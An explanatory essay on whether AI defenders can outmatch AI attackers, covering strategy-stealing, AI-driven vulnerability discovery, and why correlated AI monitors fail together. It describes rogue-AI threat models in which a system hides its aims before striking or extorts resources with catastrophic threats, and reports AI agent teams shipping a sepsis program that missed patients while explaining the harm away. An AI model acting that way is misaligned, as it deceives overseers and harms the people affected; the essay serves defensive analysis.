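*An AI defense-offense symmetry thesis* proposes that defenders need broadly all the capabilities of the AI systems they defend against. For example, hackers and security specialists both have to understand operating systems and networks and search for flaws, and terrorists and the police who fight them both need to be able to win a gunfight. If the same holds for AI, weak systems cannot protect us from strong ones, and we would need systems capable of causing a catastrophe to defend against one.

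The post says the thesis is probably too strong as stated, and gives a good reason. An attacker needs to find only one flaw, but defenders don't have to find every flaw individually, because some measures block a whole category of attack. One example is formal verification, which means proving mathematically that a program behaves as specified, and which takes very different skills from hacking. Another is Buterin's air filters, which trap particles no matter who designed the germ. Where such measures exist, defenders can be much less capable than the attacker and still be safe. Such measures are harder to name for fraud, persuasion or a novel weapon.

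### Copying the attacker's strategy

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, has argued that if the defenders do have systems as capable as the attacker's, the majority should be able to keep its share of influence by copying whatever the minority does. He calls this the strategy-stealing assumption, after a proof in game theory. In tic-tac-toe, an extra mark on the board never hurts the player who made it, so if the second player had a plan that always won, the first player could make any opening move and then follow that plan too. Both players would win, which is impossible, so no such plan exists.

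In Christiano's version, a rogue AI controls 1% of the world's resources and people control the other 99%. People can divide their share into 99 equal parts and have a loyal AI manage each part as shrewdly as the rogue AI manages its own. By symmetry, each part should do about as well as the rogue AI's, so people should keep roughly 99% of the influence over the future. This is a much better argument for relying on a majority than a headcount, because it explains how the majority would use its resources. Christiano presented it as a starting point, and he and his critics have collected many exceptions.

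People's AIs may be less effective than a rogue AI because people may not know how to build an AI that is both loyal and equally good at pursuing their interests. Or they may know how, but lose time by requiring it to get their approval before acting. Owners also make mistakes about what they want. A rogue AI might devote everything it has to gaining power, while people also want to eat, raise children and preserve some forests.

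The argument also works best when one side's loss is the other's gain. A threat to destroy everything would harm both sides, which favors the side that cares less about survival. Suppose a rogue AI demands a tenth of the world's resources and threatens an attack with a 20% chance of ruining everyone. If people believe the threat, they can concede and keep 90%, or refuse and keep 80% on average. They would gain little by making the same threat back, because the AI expects its developers to delete it anyway.

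A surprise attack is also hard to copy. If the attacker plans a first strike that nobody can block, defenders would have to strike first to copy it, which requires knowing that the attacker exists. Garfinkel and Dafoe treat the advantage of moving first as separate from the offense-defense balance, so a conflict that favors defense can still go badly for whoever is caught unprepared.

*AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* describes two ways this could happen. In the first, an AI system hides its aims while companies and governments come to depend on it, gains control of factories, and then launches a coordinated strike. In the second, a less capable system attacks hastily during or soon after its development, for example by disrupting power and banking and extorting help from people. Comparing the numbers of good and bad systems would be especially misleading in the first case,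 because the rogue AI would be counted as good until it struck.

The same post raises a legal difficulty. A defensive AI has to obey the law because its owner is liable for what it does, while an attacker can take over other people's servers and hire help with stolen money. A security company can legally do little outside its clients' machines. An AI working for the police could act only after a crime, and only within its own country. Defenders also have advantages, such as lawful access to money, staff and the cooperation of the authorities. These help a great deal over months but may help less in the first hour of an attack.

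In *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?*, Byrnes (2022) reaches a bleaker conclusion about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human abilities. He argues that even powerful good AGIs would fail to stop bad ones in many scenarios. Attack may be easier than defense, people may not trust their own AGIs enough to let them act, and the defenders may lack resources. In the worst cases, the only adequate defense is to prevent anyone from building the bad AGI. He doubts that better cybersecurity, global coordination or a more resilient society would solve these problems. He sees only extreme measures left, such as forcibly preventing anyone from building AGI or relying on friendly AGIs that do not accept human correction, and he thinks people are unlikely to carry them out well.

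His point about trust seems the hardest to answer. If people can halt a defensive AI at any moment, it may be too slow to stop an attacker, and if they can't, they have to be very sure of its intentions. The rest of the case depends on attackers keeping an advantage in at least one kind of catastrophic attack. Secure software and clean indoor air would give them fewer chances, and in the border model, thorough coverage can defeat even a very large attacking force.

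A catastrophe would not require a leap in intelligence either. Cold Takes' *AI could defeat all of us combined* argues that AI systems with roughly human abilities could come to outnumber people and control more resources, and would then have the advantage if they coordinated against us. The square law would then favor the attackers.

### What a head start is worth

Defenders could also be the ones with the lead in capability. In *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023) give a theoretical reason to expect the developers who spend the most to stay ahead. Better chips and algorithms keep making AI cheaper to train. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and about $5 in 2021. As a result, more people can afford each level of performance (the "access effect"). But the same improvements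 let the biggest spenders train more capable AI (the "performance effect"), so they would already have something better by the time a small group could afford to match their earlier systems.

If so, a few large developers will usually have a dangerous capability before it spreads. Until then, they can use it for defense, for instance by finding software flaws before weaker models can exploit them, or by giving other defenders early access.

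Pilz and colleagues list several conditions that would weaken this advantage. Performance on some tasks has a ceiling, which lets latecomers catch up. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a better model can add almost nothing. The leaders can still run more copies in such cases, which helps if the problem is coverage. Developers can also lose their lead by releasing a model's weights or having them stolen. Some dangerous tools may require little computation from the start. AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took about a thousandth of the computation used to train the language model GPT-3. And in biology, even a very capable model may fail to find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed.

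Alexander estimates that the best closed models are about six months ahead of the best open ones. Attackers can remove an open model's safeguards, so defenders have roughly that long before a capability reaches attackers who can't train, steal or misuse a leading model.

Whether a six-month lead is enough depends on how long the countermeasure takes. If defenders need four months to deploy it, they finish two months before the attackers catch up, but if they need eighteen, they are exposed for a year. If a new dangerous capability appeared every year and each took eighteen months to counter, defenders would always be exposed to at least one, even though they never lost their lead.

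More defenders can finish the work sooner if they can divide it, as they can when checking a large body of code. Six months of checking could remove many weaknesses. But six months is too short to replace the old equipment in every hospital or install new ventilation in every school, and extra AI systems would speed up only part of those jobs.

A head start over open models also does not protect against the leading developers' own systems. If the newest and most capable model goes rogue, the attacker has the six-month lead, and the defenders have to stop it with earlier models.

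## Finding software flaws before the attacker does

Defenders who greatly outnumber attackers may still not find software flaws first, even though they can divide the work of searching the code. In 2001 the computer scientist Ross Anderson argued in *Why Information Security is Hard* that defenders could do thousands of times as much work as an attacker and still miss the flaw the attacker finds.

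In Anderson's example, Paddy works for the IRA and wants to break into a British Army computer to steal a list of informers. Brian works for the army and has to find the bugs in its software before Paddy does. The software is Windows 2000, which he supposes has a million bugs, each of which turns up on average once in a billion hours of testing. Paddy has a day job and can test for only 1,000 hours a year. Brian has the source code, dozens of PhDs and help from allied governments, which give him 10 million hours.

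A million bugs that each turn up once in a billion hours amount to one bug per thousand hours of testing, so Paddy finds one in his first year. Anderson writes that Brian finds 100,000, which gives him a 10% chance of having found Paddy's. But Brian would need 100 million hours to find that many, and he has 10 million. He therefore finds about 10,000 bugs, and his chance of having found Paddy's is only 1%. The correction strengthens Anderson's point, because Paddy almost certainly still has a way in even though Brian does ten thousand times as much work.

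More time doesn't solve Brian's problem. Anderson says Brian will have found Paddy's bug after ten years, but Paddy will have found nine more by then. Even this is too generous to Brian, who has only about a 10% chance of finding any particular bug in ten years under the corrected figures. Anderson adds that Microsoft would have stopped reading Brian's flood of reports by then.

Most bugs are harmless. If only 1% of them matter for security, Paddy needs a hundred volunteers to find one useful bug a year, or has to trade with other groups. But Brian still has only a 1% chance of knowing about it.

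### When more searching helps the defender

Garfinkel and Dafoe express this race as a formula. Suppose a system has N vulnerabilities, and measure each side's effort by the number it can expect to find, A for the attacker and D for the defender. The expected number of zero-days that the attacker ends up with is

E[S] = min(N, A) × (N − min(N, D)) / N

The first part is the number of flaws the attacker finds, and the rest is the share of all flaws that the defender has missed. Anderson's printed figures give 1 × 900,000 / 1,000,000, or 0.9 zero-days, and the corrected ones give 0.99. But if D reaches N, the defender has found every flaw, and the result is zero however hard the attacker works. This is another case of saturation, with flaws in place of points along a front.

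Getting to saturation is unpleasant, though. Suppose better tools speed up Paddy and Brian equally, so that Brian always does ten thousand times as much work as Paddy.

| Speed-up for both sides | Bugs Paddy finds in a year | Bugs Brian finds in a year | Paddy's expected zero-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 10,000 | 0.99 |
| 10 times | 10 | 100,000 | 9 |
| 50 times | 50 | 500,000 | 25 |
| 90 times | 90 | 900,000 | 9 |
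| 100 times | 100 | 1,000,000 | 0 |

If a tool lets everyone find bugs ten times faster, Paddy, the attacker, gets nine times as many zero-days. Outnumbering him starts to help Brian, the defender, only when Brian can find more than half of all the bugs.

The formula also underestimates how hard it is to find the last flaws, because it assumes that each hour of searching yields as many new flaws as the last until none remain. In practice, searchers keep running into flaws they already know. If bugs turn up at random, as in Anderson's example, Paddy's stock of zero-days grows until the speed-up reaches a hundredfold, when he has about 37. It doesn't fall back below one until the speed-up reaches about 650 times. Garfinkel and Dafoe find that the basic pattern holds despite diminishing returns, but on these numbers the dangerous period becomes much longer.

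They give four conditions that together are enough to produce this rise and fall, in software or at a border:

- Full coverage of a point defeats an attack there. In software, a flaw that the defender has found is no longer a zero-day.
- With enough effort, the defender can fully cover every point.
- With less effort, the defender is likely to leave some point that the attacker can exploit.
- The attack as a whole fails if it fails at every point, and achieves something if it succeeds at even one.

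The first condition leaves out repair, which can take a long time. The second is the most doubtful for software, because developers keep adding flaws. If they add 1,000 a year and defenders find a tenth of the existing flaws each year, the number of unknown flaws settles at about 10,000. Finding nine-tenths each year would lower that to about 1,100, so attackers would have far fewer flaws to look for but would not run out.

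### How often two people find the same flaw

Whether real defenders are near saturation depends on how often they find the flaws that attackers have found. Governments have long wanted to know this too, because some keep zero-days for spying and hope that nobody else will find them.

Rescorla, in *Is finding security holes a good idea?*, doubted that defenders' searches achieved much at all. When a developer announces a flaw and releases a patch, attackers learn about the flaw as well, and they attack everyone who has not yet installed the patch. So disclosing a flaw reduces the expected damage only if

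p × (C_private + C_public) > C_public

Here p is the chance that attackers would otherwise have found the flaw themselves, C_private is the damage they would do while only a few of them knew about it, and C_public is the damage once everyone knows. If the private damage is a fifth of the public damage, for example, p has to be above 83%.

To estimate p, Rescorla tested whether searchers find fewer flaws as software gets older, which would suggest that they are using up the supply. He grouped 1,391 vulnerabilities from a public database by the year each first appeared in released software. Of the groups from 1997 to 2000, only the 1999 group showed a clear decline in discoveries. When he pooled all the flaws, which he says exaggerates the decline, his fitted curve implied that searchers used up half the supply in a little under three years. He concluded that the data could not rule out a constant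 rate of discovery, in which case p would be close to zero.

His calculation assumes that every remaining flaw is equally likely to turn up next. He admits that this probably isn't quite true, and that some flaws are obvious enough for several people to find while many others go almost untouched. That would hurt defenders in a different way, because they would keep removing the flaws that any beginner could find while a patient attacker worked on the rest.

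Researchers at the think tank RAND later had more direct evidence, a private collection of zero-days from 2002 to 2016. Ablon's *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* defines the collision rate as the percentage of vulnerabilities that others independently discover and disclose in a given period. According to CyberScoop, this rate was 0.87% after 90 days, 5.7% after a year and 40% after fourteen years. An attacker with a hundred such zero-days would expect about 94 to remain undisclosed after a year.

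Lawfare's *Adding Data to the VEP Debate* cautions that the collection is small and may be unusual. It also notes that the study measured how often zero-days become public, which is not quite what critics of government secrecy most want to know. But this measure seems close to the right one for a contest between attackers and defenders, since defenders can fix a flaw only after someone tells them about it.

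*Taking Stock* (Herr, Schneier and Morris, 2017) found higher rates using a different method. It examined 2,679 records of mostly high-severity or critical flaws and counted how many at least two separate parties had reported. The overall rate was 12.7%, compared with earlier estimates of 1% to 9%.

| Software | Flaws | Reported by more than one party | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chrome (web browser) | 1,798 | 195 | 10.8% |
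| Firefox (web browser) | 472 | 66 | 14.0% |
| Android (phone operating system) | 352 | 77 | 21.9% |
| OpenSSL (encryption library) | 57 | 2 | 3.5% |

In Chrome and Android, more than 60% of the rediscoveries came within a month of the first report. The true rediscovery rates are probably higher, because few people report a flaw that already has a patch, and records are incomplete. For example, two teams found the Heartbleed flaw in OpenSSL within days of each other in 2014, but OpenSSL's list of flaws credits only one.

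These rates may still overstate how often defenders find what attackers have found. The people in the records wanted to report flaws, sometimes for a bounty, and many used similar tools on the same popular programs. An attacker who wants a zero-day to last has good reason to look where those people don't. This may partly explain why the RAND rate is so much lower.

Even the Android figure would leave an attacker with 78 of every hundred flaws. At the RAND rate, the attacker would still have 94 after a year, and doubling the chance that defenders find each flaw would reduce that to 89. So in the years these studies cover, a larger majority of defenders would have done little to reduce the number of flaws available to attackers.

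### From sparse to dense search

AI may change this because it removes the shortage of skilled people. One writer on AI and hacking argued in 2026 that the search for flaws is moving from sparse to dense. In a sparse search, attackers and defenders each examine a small part of the code, so they rarely find the same flaws. In a dense search, defenders examine nearly all of the code, leaving few new flaws for attackers to find.

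Fuzzing, an earlier kind of automation, feeds a program huge numbers of odd inputs until one makes it crash. It has uncovered many flaws, but someone has to set it up for each program, much critical software has had little fuzzing, and many kinds of flaw escape it. An AI model can read almost any code without such preparation. Developers can also use the model to check new programs before release, so that they reach users with far fewer flaws.

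The same writer guesses that Anthropic's Mythos Preview, together with earlier models and tools, has found 70–80% of the severe flaws in the code it reviewed. If so, no later model will find as many old flaws in that code, because there aren't enough left. The writer reasons that most serious flaws are fairly easy to spot once somebody reads the right code with security in mind, and nobody had done so for most of this code. Some flaws are harder to spot, such as those that appear only when two operations happen in an unlucky order, or subtle weaknesses in cryptographic protocols.

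This is only a guess, and the writer accepts that the opposite view is also reasonable, that each new generation of models may find deeper flaws that earlier ones could not. If the remaining 20–30% are flaws that nobody happened to reach, an attacker who searches at random will mostly find flaws that defenders already know, but if they are the flaws that are hardest to find, an attacker with a better model may find almost only flaws that defenders have missed.

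Defenders appear to have missed many flaws even in important code. OpenSSL's developers announced twelve new flaws in January 2026, and Schneier on Security's *AI Found Twelve New Vulnerabilities in OpenSSL* (2026) quotes the security firm AISLE as saying that its AI system discovered all of them. The firm also takes credit for 13 of the 14 OpenSSL flaws catalogued for 2025. These discoveries show how sparse the earlier search was, but not how many flaws remain.

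Many flaws may remain in a piece of software even when a search is finding fewer and fewer of them. In *Benchmarking Open-Ended Vulnerability Discovery in Windows Kernel Binaries*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) had seven AI models search twelve parts of the Windows kernel, the core of the operating system, without any hint of where the flaws were. Each model could produce the same number of tokens (short pieces of text). xAI's Grok 4.7 found 18 flaws in the first third of its token budget, 6 in the second and 1 in the last. OpenAI's GPT-6 Sol found 51, 22 and 43 in the same code and was still finding more when its budget ran out, so anyone who had used only Grok might have wrongly thought the code was nearly clean.

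So a searcher can stop finding new flaws long before it has found them all. Across all their experiments, Kim and colleagues confirmed 146 distinct flaws that still crashed a version of Windows released nine months after the one the models had searched. In late 2026, defenders were not close to finding all the flaws, at least in this code.

### Whether AI models find the same flaws

The formula assumes that the flaws the attacker finds are statistically independent of those the defender finds. If both tend to find the same flaws, the defender does better, because the attacker can use only the ones the defender missed. If both run the same tool and get identical results, the attacker has no zero-days. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought that highly optimized tools might produce more overlap than people working in their own ways.

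There are already signs that people using the same AI tools find the same bugs. TechRadar's *'Almost entirely unmanageable'* reports that in May 2026 Linus Torvalds, who leads development of the Linux kernel, complained of "different people finding the same things with the same tools". The duplicates had nearly overwhelmed the project's private security mailing list. Linux developers now have to report AI-found bugs publicly, according to Tom's Hardware's *Linus Torvalds says flood of duplicate AI-generated vulnerability reports*. The duplication wastes defenders' time, but it is also good news for them, because attackers who use those tools will presumably find bugs that defenders already know about.

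*How Much Does the Harness Matter, and for Whom?* (Galea Curmi and Wilde, 2026) provides the most detailed measurement. Galea Curmi and Wilde had 24 AI models search the same program twice each and confirmed 265 distinct security flaws. A single run found about 70 of them on average. The best model found 160 (60%) in its two runs.

They also report that 35% to 83% of all the flaws a model found across its two runs turned up in both, depending on the model. If an attacker and a defender each ran the same model once and found similar numbers of flaws, the defender would therefore find between about 52% and 91% of the flaws the attacker found. That is far higher than the 5.7% a year in the RAND collection, though these models were all searching one fairly small body of code.

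Using several models helps further. Just 38 of the 265 flaws, or 14%, were found by only one of the 24 models. An attacker with one of these models would therefore have found, on average, fewer than two flaws that a defender running the other 23 had missed, although one flaw may be enough for an attack.

Each confirmed flaw cost between about one cent and $2.90 to find, depending on the model, so both defenders and attackers can afford to run many models. Defenders' advantage in total computing power helps because it lets them run more models, more times, on each piece of code.

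False alarms reduce the benefit somewhat. Each model rechecked its own reports to remove mistakes, and in doing so discarded about a tenth of the real defects it had found. An attacker can be less careful, since following up a false lead takes only a little time.

*HoF-Bench* (2026) tested whether cheaper models could find 95 flaws that AI systems had already discovered. The best of ten models found 65 in four attempts, and all ten together found 84 in forty attempts. One attempt each by four leading models would find about 68, barely more than the best model's 65. Combining cheaper models reduced cost more than it increased coverage. Twelve attempts split among three inexpensive models found 70 flaws for $66, while the best model's four attempts cost $128.

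If cheap models can find nearly nine-tenths of such flaws, defenders don't need the most advanced model to remove most of what an ordinary attacker could find. But *HoF-Bench* doesn't measure how well models find flaws that no AI system has discovered yet, and results on harder flaws are less encouraging. *Benchmarking Mythos-Linked Bug Rediscovery* (2026) gave three models the files containing six flaws associated with Mythos. GPT-5.5 found two of them, Claude Opus 4.7 found one and Kimi K2 found none. Six flaws are too few to establish a rate, and it is unclear how much of the original success in finding them came from the model itself rather than from a longer or better-organized search.

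Kim and colleagues found a similar gap between inspecting code and recognizing its flaws. In 77 of 110 cases where a model discovered an unknown flaw, another model had already inspected the same function, a small unit of the program, and never reported a flaw there. One model, GLM 5.3, inspected 113 of the 154 functions in which the seven models found flaws, but reported flaws in only 13. More copies of GLM would have covered more code, but GLM had already inspected most of the functions where flaws were found.

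How the search is organized also matters. PentesterLab (2026) describes a test in which Anthropic gave 45 AI agents a shared forum and asked them to find vulnerabilities in 15 open-source projects. The agents could specialize, share tools and check one another's work. They found many flaws that agents working separately had missed, and the two sets of findings overlapped surprisingly little. An attacker could therefore find flaws that defenders missed by organizing the search differently or concentrating on code that defenders tend to neglect.

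Overlap therefore protects best against attackers who use widely available models in the usual way, because defenders can run those models first, several times each. It protects much less against an attacker who has a better model than the defenders do.

### Having fewer flaws to find

Defenders can also escape Anderson's trap by changing the software so that there is less to search for. Anderson suggested two ways of doing this that work quite differently.

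One approach is to remove a whole class of flaws with a single fix. His example was the stack overflow, in which a program writes more data into an area of memory than fits there. If half of all security-critical bugs were of this kind, he wrote, a new compiler (the program that turns source code into something a computer can run) might remove them all. Memory-safe programming languages do something similar on a larger scale by preventing programs from reading or writing memory they shouldn't.

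In the main Windows comparison, at least 178 of the 248 flaws (72%) involved memory errors of the kind that memory-safe languages are designed to prevent. The share among all Windows flaws is probably lower, because the test counted only flaws that crash the kernel, and memory errors are especially likely to do that.

The program that Galea Curmi and Wilde studied was written in TypeScript, which is already memory-safe, and the models still found 265 flaws in it. The largest group, of 68, let users get around the program's rules or safeguards. Another 55 involved tricks such as making the server send requests to a destination the attacker chose, and 29 exposed passwords or other secrets. A safer language would not have prevented most of these, because the program was doing what its developers had written it to do.

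Removing a class of flaws also does not change the race between attacker and defender. If half of the million bugs disappeared, Paddy would need two years instead of one to find a bug, unless he recruited a friend to help. Brian would still have only a 1% chance of knowing about each bug that Paddy found in a year.

Anderson's other suggestion, which helps defenders much more, was to make the security-critical part of the system small enough for them to find all its bugs. Suppose that part is a thousandth of the software and contains 1,000 of the million bugs. If both sides spend all their time on it, each bug turns up once in a million hours instead of once in a billion. Paddy still finds one bug a year, but Brian has enough time to find every bug ten times over, and the chance that he misses Paddy's is about one in 22,000. His ten-thousand-to-one majority is therefore almost decisive, though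 it was of little use across the whole of Windows.

But keeping the number of lines low is not enough by itself. In the Windows test, three components that read the contents of disks contained 14% of the functions but 75% of the findings. One of them had 63 findings in fewer than 6,000 functions, while the main kernel program had 14 in almost 35,000. The models may have been better at testing disk formats. Still, the result suggests that developers could do a lot of good by rewriting or isolating a few components that handle complicated input from outside.

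Formal verification goes further, because a proof that a program meets its specification covers every possible input, including those that no tester would think of. It has worked best on small programs. The developers of seL4, an operating system kernel of roughly 10,000 lines, completed such a proof in 2009, whereas Anderson puts Windows 2000 at 35 million lines. AI systems that can write proofs should make larger projects feasible. But somebody still has to specify correctly what the program should do, including who may see which data, because a proof does not detect errors in the specification.

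Anderson did not expect software companies to shrink their critical code anytime soon. Companies such as Microsoft succeeded by making it easy for developers to write applications for their systems, and strict limits on what those applications could do would have driven developers away. AI could reduce this obstacle by doing much of the extra work of adapting old programs, but every rewritten program is new code that someone has to check.

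## Defensive systems that fail together or cause harm themselves

When an attacker and a defender run the same AI model, they tend to find the same software flaws, which helps the defender. But defenders that run the same model also tend to miss the same attacks. If a bank runs a thousand copies of the model and a fraudulent payment gets past one, it will probably get past the others too.

Engineers call this a common-mode failure: many parts of a system fail at once because they share a cause, such as the same model, the same training or the same faulty update. The earlier calculation for layered checks leaves it out, because it assumes that each check errs independently. To include it, suppose that a share f of attacks gets past every copy, however many there are. On all other attacks, each copy independently misses a share m. The share of attacks that all k copies miss is then

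f + (1 − f) × m^k

As k grows, the second term shrinks toward zero and the first stays constant, so the miss rate never drops below f. The table assumes that each copy misses one in ten of the attacks it can catch.

| Copies | Attacks missed if no attack beats every copy | Attacks missed if 1% of attacks beat every copy |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10.9% |
| 2 | 1% | 2% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.001% |
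| 1,000 | practically none | 1% |

Five independent checks limited an attacker who made a thousand attempts to a 1% chance of success. But if the checks are copies of one defensive system, and 1% of attacks beat every copy, the same attacker will almost certainly get through by trying a thousand different attacks, even if the defenders add a million more copies.

Even this is optimistic, because it assumes the attacker picks attacks at random. A real attacker looks for attacks that work and can keep using them until somebody notices.

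### How many independent judges there are

Copies of one model are an extreme case. Different models may share some errors and not others, and a formula from survey research gives a rough idea of how much that costs. Suppose k judges each score how suspicious an action looks, and a defender averages the scores to cancel out the judges' individual errors. Let r be the correlation between any two judges' errors, which is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they are identical. The variance of the averaged error is (1 + (k − 1) × r) / k times that of a single judge. With n independent judges it would be 1/n times. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of independent judges:

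n = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

A thousand judges with a correlation of r = 0.5 therefore count as 1,000 / 500.5, or about two, independent judges. The effective number can't exceed 1/r, however many judges the defender adds.

| Correlation between judges' errors | What 10 judges are worth | What 1,000 judges are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 91 |
| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 |

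Even a correlation of 0.01, which would be hard to notice in a test, makes a thousand judges worth fewer than a hundred.

The formula describes averaging, so it doesn't directly give the chance that every judge misses an attack. For two judges, Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, write the chance that both make the same mistake as

p₁p₂ + r × √(p₁(1 − p₁)) × √(p₂(1 − p₂))

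where p₁ and p₂ are the two error rates. Two detectors that each miss one attack in ten would both miss 1% of attacks if their errors were unrelated. With a correlation of 0.5 they both miss 5.5%, so the second detector removes less than half of what the first one lets through.

### Programs written separately

Engineers of safety-critical systems hoped to avoid shared failures by having several teams write the same program without consulting each other. The computer runs all the versions and takes the majority's answer, so one team's mistake does no harm unless other versions fail on the same input. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, Knight and Leveson tested whether independently written programs also fail independently. They first presented their results in 1985.

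Students at two universities wrote 27 versions of a program that reads radar data and decides whether to launch an interceptor missile. Knight and Leveson ran every version on a million random inputs. The versions were very reliable, and six never failed. But on 1,255 inputs at least two versions failed together, and on two inputs eight did. *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* (Brilliant, Knight and Leveson, 1990) describes this as substantially more joint failures than there would be if the versions failed independently. One likely reason is that some inputs are hard for everybody, so even people who have never met make mistakes on the same ones.

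Some supporters of the method attacked the experiment. Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that they had examined one hypothesis about the method, that the versions fail independently. Their result leaves open whether several versions are better than one, but it means that nobody should calculate the benefit by multiplying the versions' failure rates.

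Testing can't easily justify multiplying failure rates, either. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming independence for software that has to be extremely reliable. If three versions of a program each fail once in a thousand runs, independence implies that all three fail together once in a billion, and checking that would take billions of runs. The problem is milder for five AI detectors whose miss rates multiply to one in 100,000, but testing that figure would still take hundreds of thousands of realistic attacks.

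Cost also held the method back, since ten versions cost about ten times as much as one. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming?* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. But if one model writes all the versions, they share an author, unlike those in Knight and Leveson's experiment.

### How often language models make the same mistakes

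*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions, and those of 71 models to 14,042 questions. Good models agree mostly because they are right, so the study measured how often two models chose the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the larger group of models, pairs did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% if they had picked wrong answers at random. In the smaller group, the figures were 60% and 33%.

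Models from the same company, or with the same underlying design, agreed on more of their errors. More accurate models also agreed on more of their errors, even when their developers and designs differed. This suggests that as models improve, they will increasingly share the errors they still make. It doesn't mean that progress makes defenders worse, because better models make fewer errors overall.

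Models from different companies can also make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no published connection between the two models.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) applied the formula for effective judges to a panel of nine models from seven families. In the main test, the models decided whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither, for 1,000 pairs of sentences that 100 people had labeled. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.39, so the nine judges were worth about 2.2 independent ones. The panel's majority was right 72.0% of the time, and its best member 71.8%. If the models' errors had been independent, the majority would have been right about 94% of the time.

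All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items. If their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. The panel's unanimous answers were wrong 9% of the time. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more alike.

These were hard judgments about language, and people often disagree on them too. Still, Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would be worth four to six independent judges on the same tasks, about twice as many as the nine models were worth. Human judges apparently make more varied mistakes than models do.

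The quantity most relevant to a defender is f, the share of cases in which every defensive system fails. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) measured the equivalent share for 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 competition mathematics problems, or 5.2%. With so few cases, the true figure could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, and any mistakes in the answer key would inflate the measured one. In further tests, the share that every model failed was 7.9% for programming tasks and 12.7% for graduate-level science questions without multiple-choice options.

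Chen also shows that the correlation between pairs of models doesn't determine how often all of them fail at once. Two groups of models can have the same error rates and pairwise correlations, yet differ in how often every model fails on the same problem. In the mathematics test, the pairwise correlations implied that all the models would fail on about 2% of problems, less than half the actual share. A defender who compares models only two at a time may therefore seriously underestimate how often they all fail together.

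Pairing models from different developers, the obvious remedy, made little difference to how often both accepted a false claim in a study by Gorbett and colleagues. The study had 15 open-weight models from five families judge whether claims were true, and used two methods to read each model's verdicts from its internal activity. With the first method, errors were less correlated in pairs from different families than in pairs from the same family (0.26 against 0.36). But both models still accepted 8.9% of the false claims, compared with 9.8% for same-family pairs. With the second method, the mixed pairs did slightly worse, at 8.9% against 8.4%.

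Individual pairs ranged from 0.5% to 29%, a far bigger difference than the one between mixed and unmixed pairs. A defender would therefore do better to choose a second model for its accuracy than for its developer.

These studies measured how often models go wrong together on questions that nobody designed to fool them. Shared failures may be more common when an attacker searches for them, and less common in narrow jobs such as recognizing known malware, where developers can train a detector on many examples. Still, the results make it hard to believe that a dozen leading models amount to a dozen independent defenders.

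### A security product that crashed its users

Defenders can also fail together without any attacker. On 19 July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update to Falcon, a program that monitors computers for signs of attack. The update made Falcon read memory it shouldn't have, and because Falcon runs deep inside Windows, the error crashed the whole computer. CrowdStrike had checked the update before release, but a bug in the checking software let it through.

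CrowdStrike withdrew the update after 78 minutes. By then, Microsoft estimated, 8.5 million machines had crashed. That was under 1% of all Windows machines, but it included many that airlines, hospitals and banks depended on. Airlines canceled thousands of flights. Technicians had to repair many of the machines by hand, because the machines kept crashing before they could receive a corrected file.

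If Falcon had been running on more computers, more would have crashed. A company that had protected half its machines with a different product would have kept that half running. But if it had installed both products on every machine to catch more attacks, crashes would have been more likely, because either product could bring a machine down.

CrowdStrike has since released such updates in stages, starting with a small group of computers. This limits the damage from a bad update, but the computers that receive a good update last stay exposed for longer. Developers of AI defenders face the same choice, because changing a model for all its users at once can remove a blind spot everywhere within minutes or introduce a new one just as quickly.

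### When each agent leaves the problem to another

A group can also fail at something any one of its members would have managed alone. Bystanders are less likely to help in an emergency if they think others are there to help, an effect that psychologists have studied since the 1960s and call diffusion of responsibility.

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) found something similar in AI agents. In one task, agents had to build a program that decides which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and cost no more than $1,000 per patient on average. No program could do both, so the agents had to decide how many patients to miss to save money. In some runs, a single agent did the job. In others, a manager agent divided it among eight programmer agents running on the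 same model. The researchers typically repeated each arrangement about 30 times.

With Anthropic's Mythos Preview, the teams' programs caught 59 percentage points fewer sepsis cases than the single agent's. The gap was 36 points for Claude Opus 4.7 and 35 for Opus 4.6, but only about 5 for Opus 4.1 and 1 for Sonnet 4.6. On a second task, recommending news articles without spreading misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the other four models had gaps of 12 to 17. So a developer can't tell how a team will behave by testing one agent, or even by testing the same team on a different task.

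Srinivasan and colleagues had another model read the agents' transcripts to find out what went wrong. Agents in teams were less likely to test the finished program and less likely to notice that it would harm patients. When they did notice, they were less likely to try to fix it, and some explained the harm away or treated dealing with it as another agent's job. These differences statistically accounted for 84% of the gap in the sepsis task. In the news task, they consistently explained part of the gap only for Opus 4.7, so diffusion of responsibility is probably not the only cause.

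People often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, since one that rewrites others' work whenever it sees fit could also do a lot of damage. This becomes a problem when nobody is responsible for the safety of the whole system.

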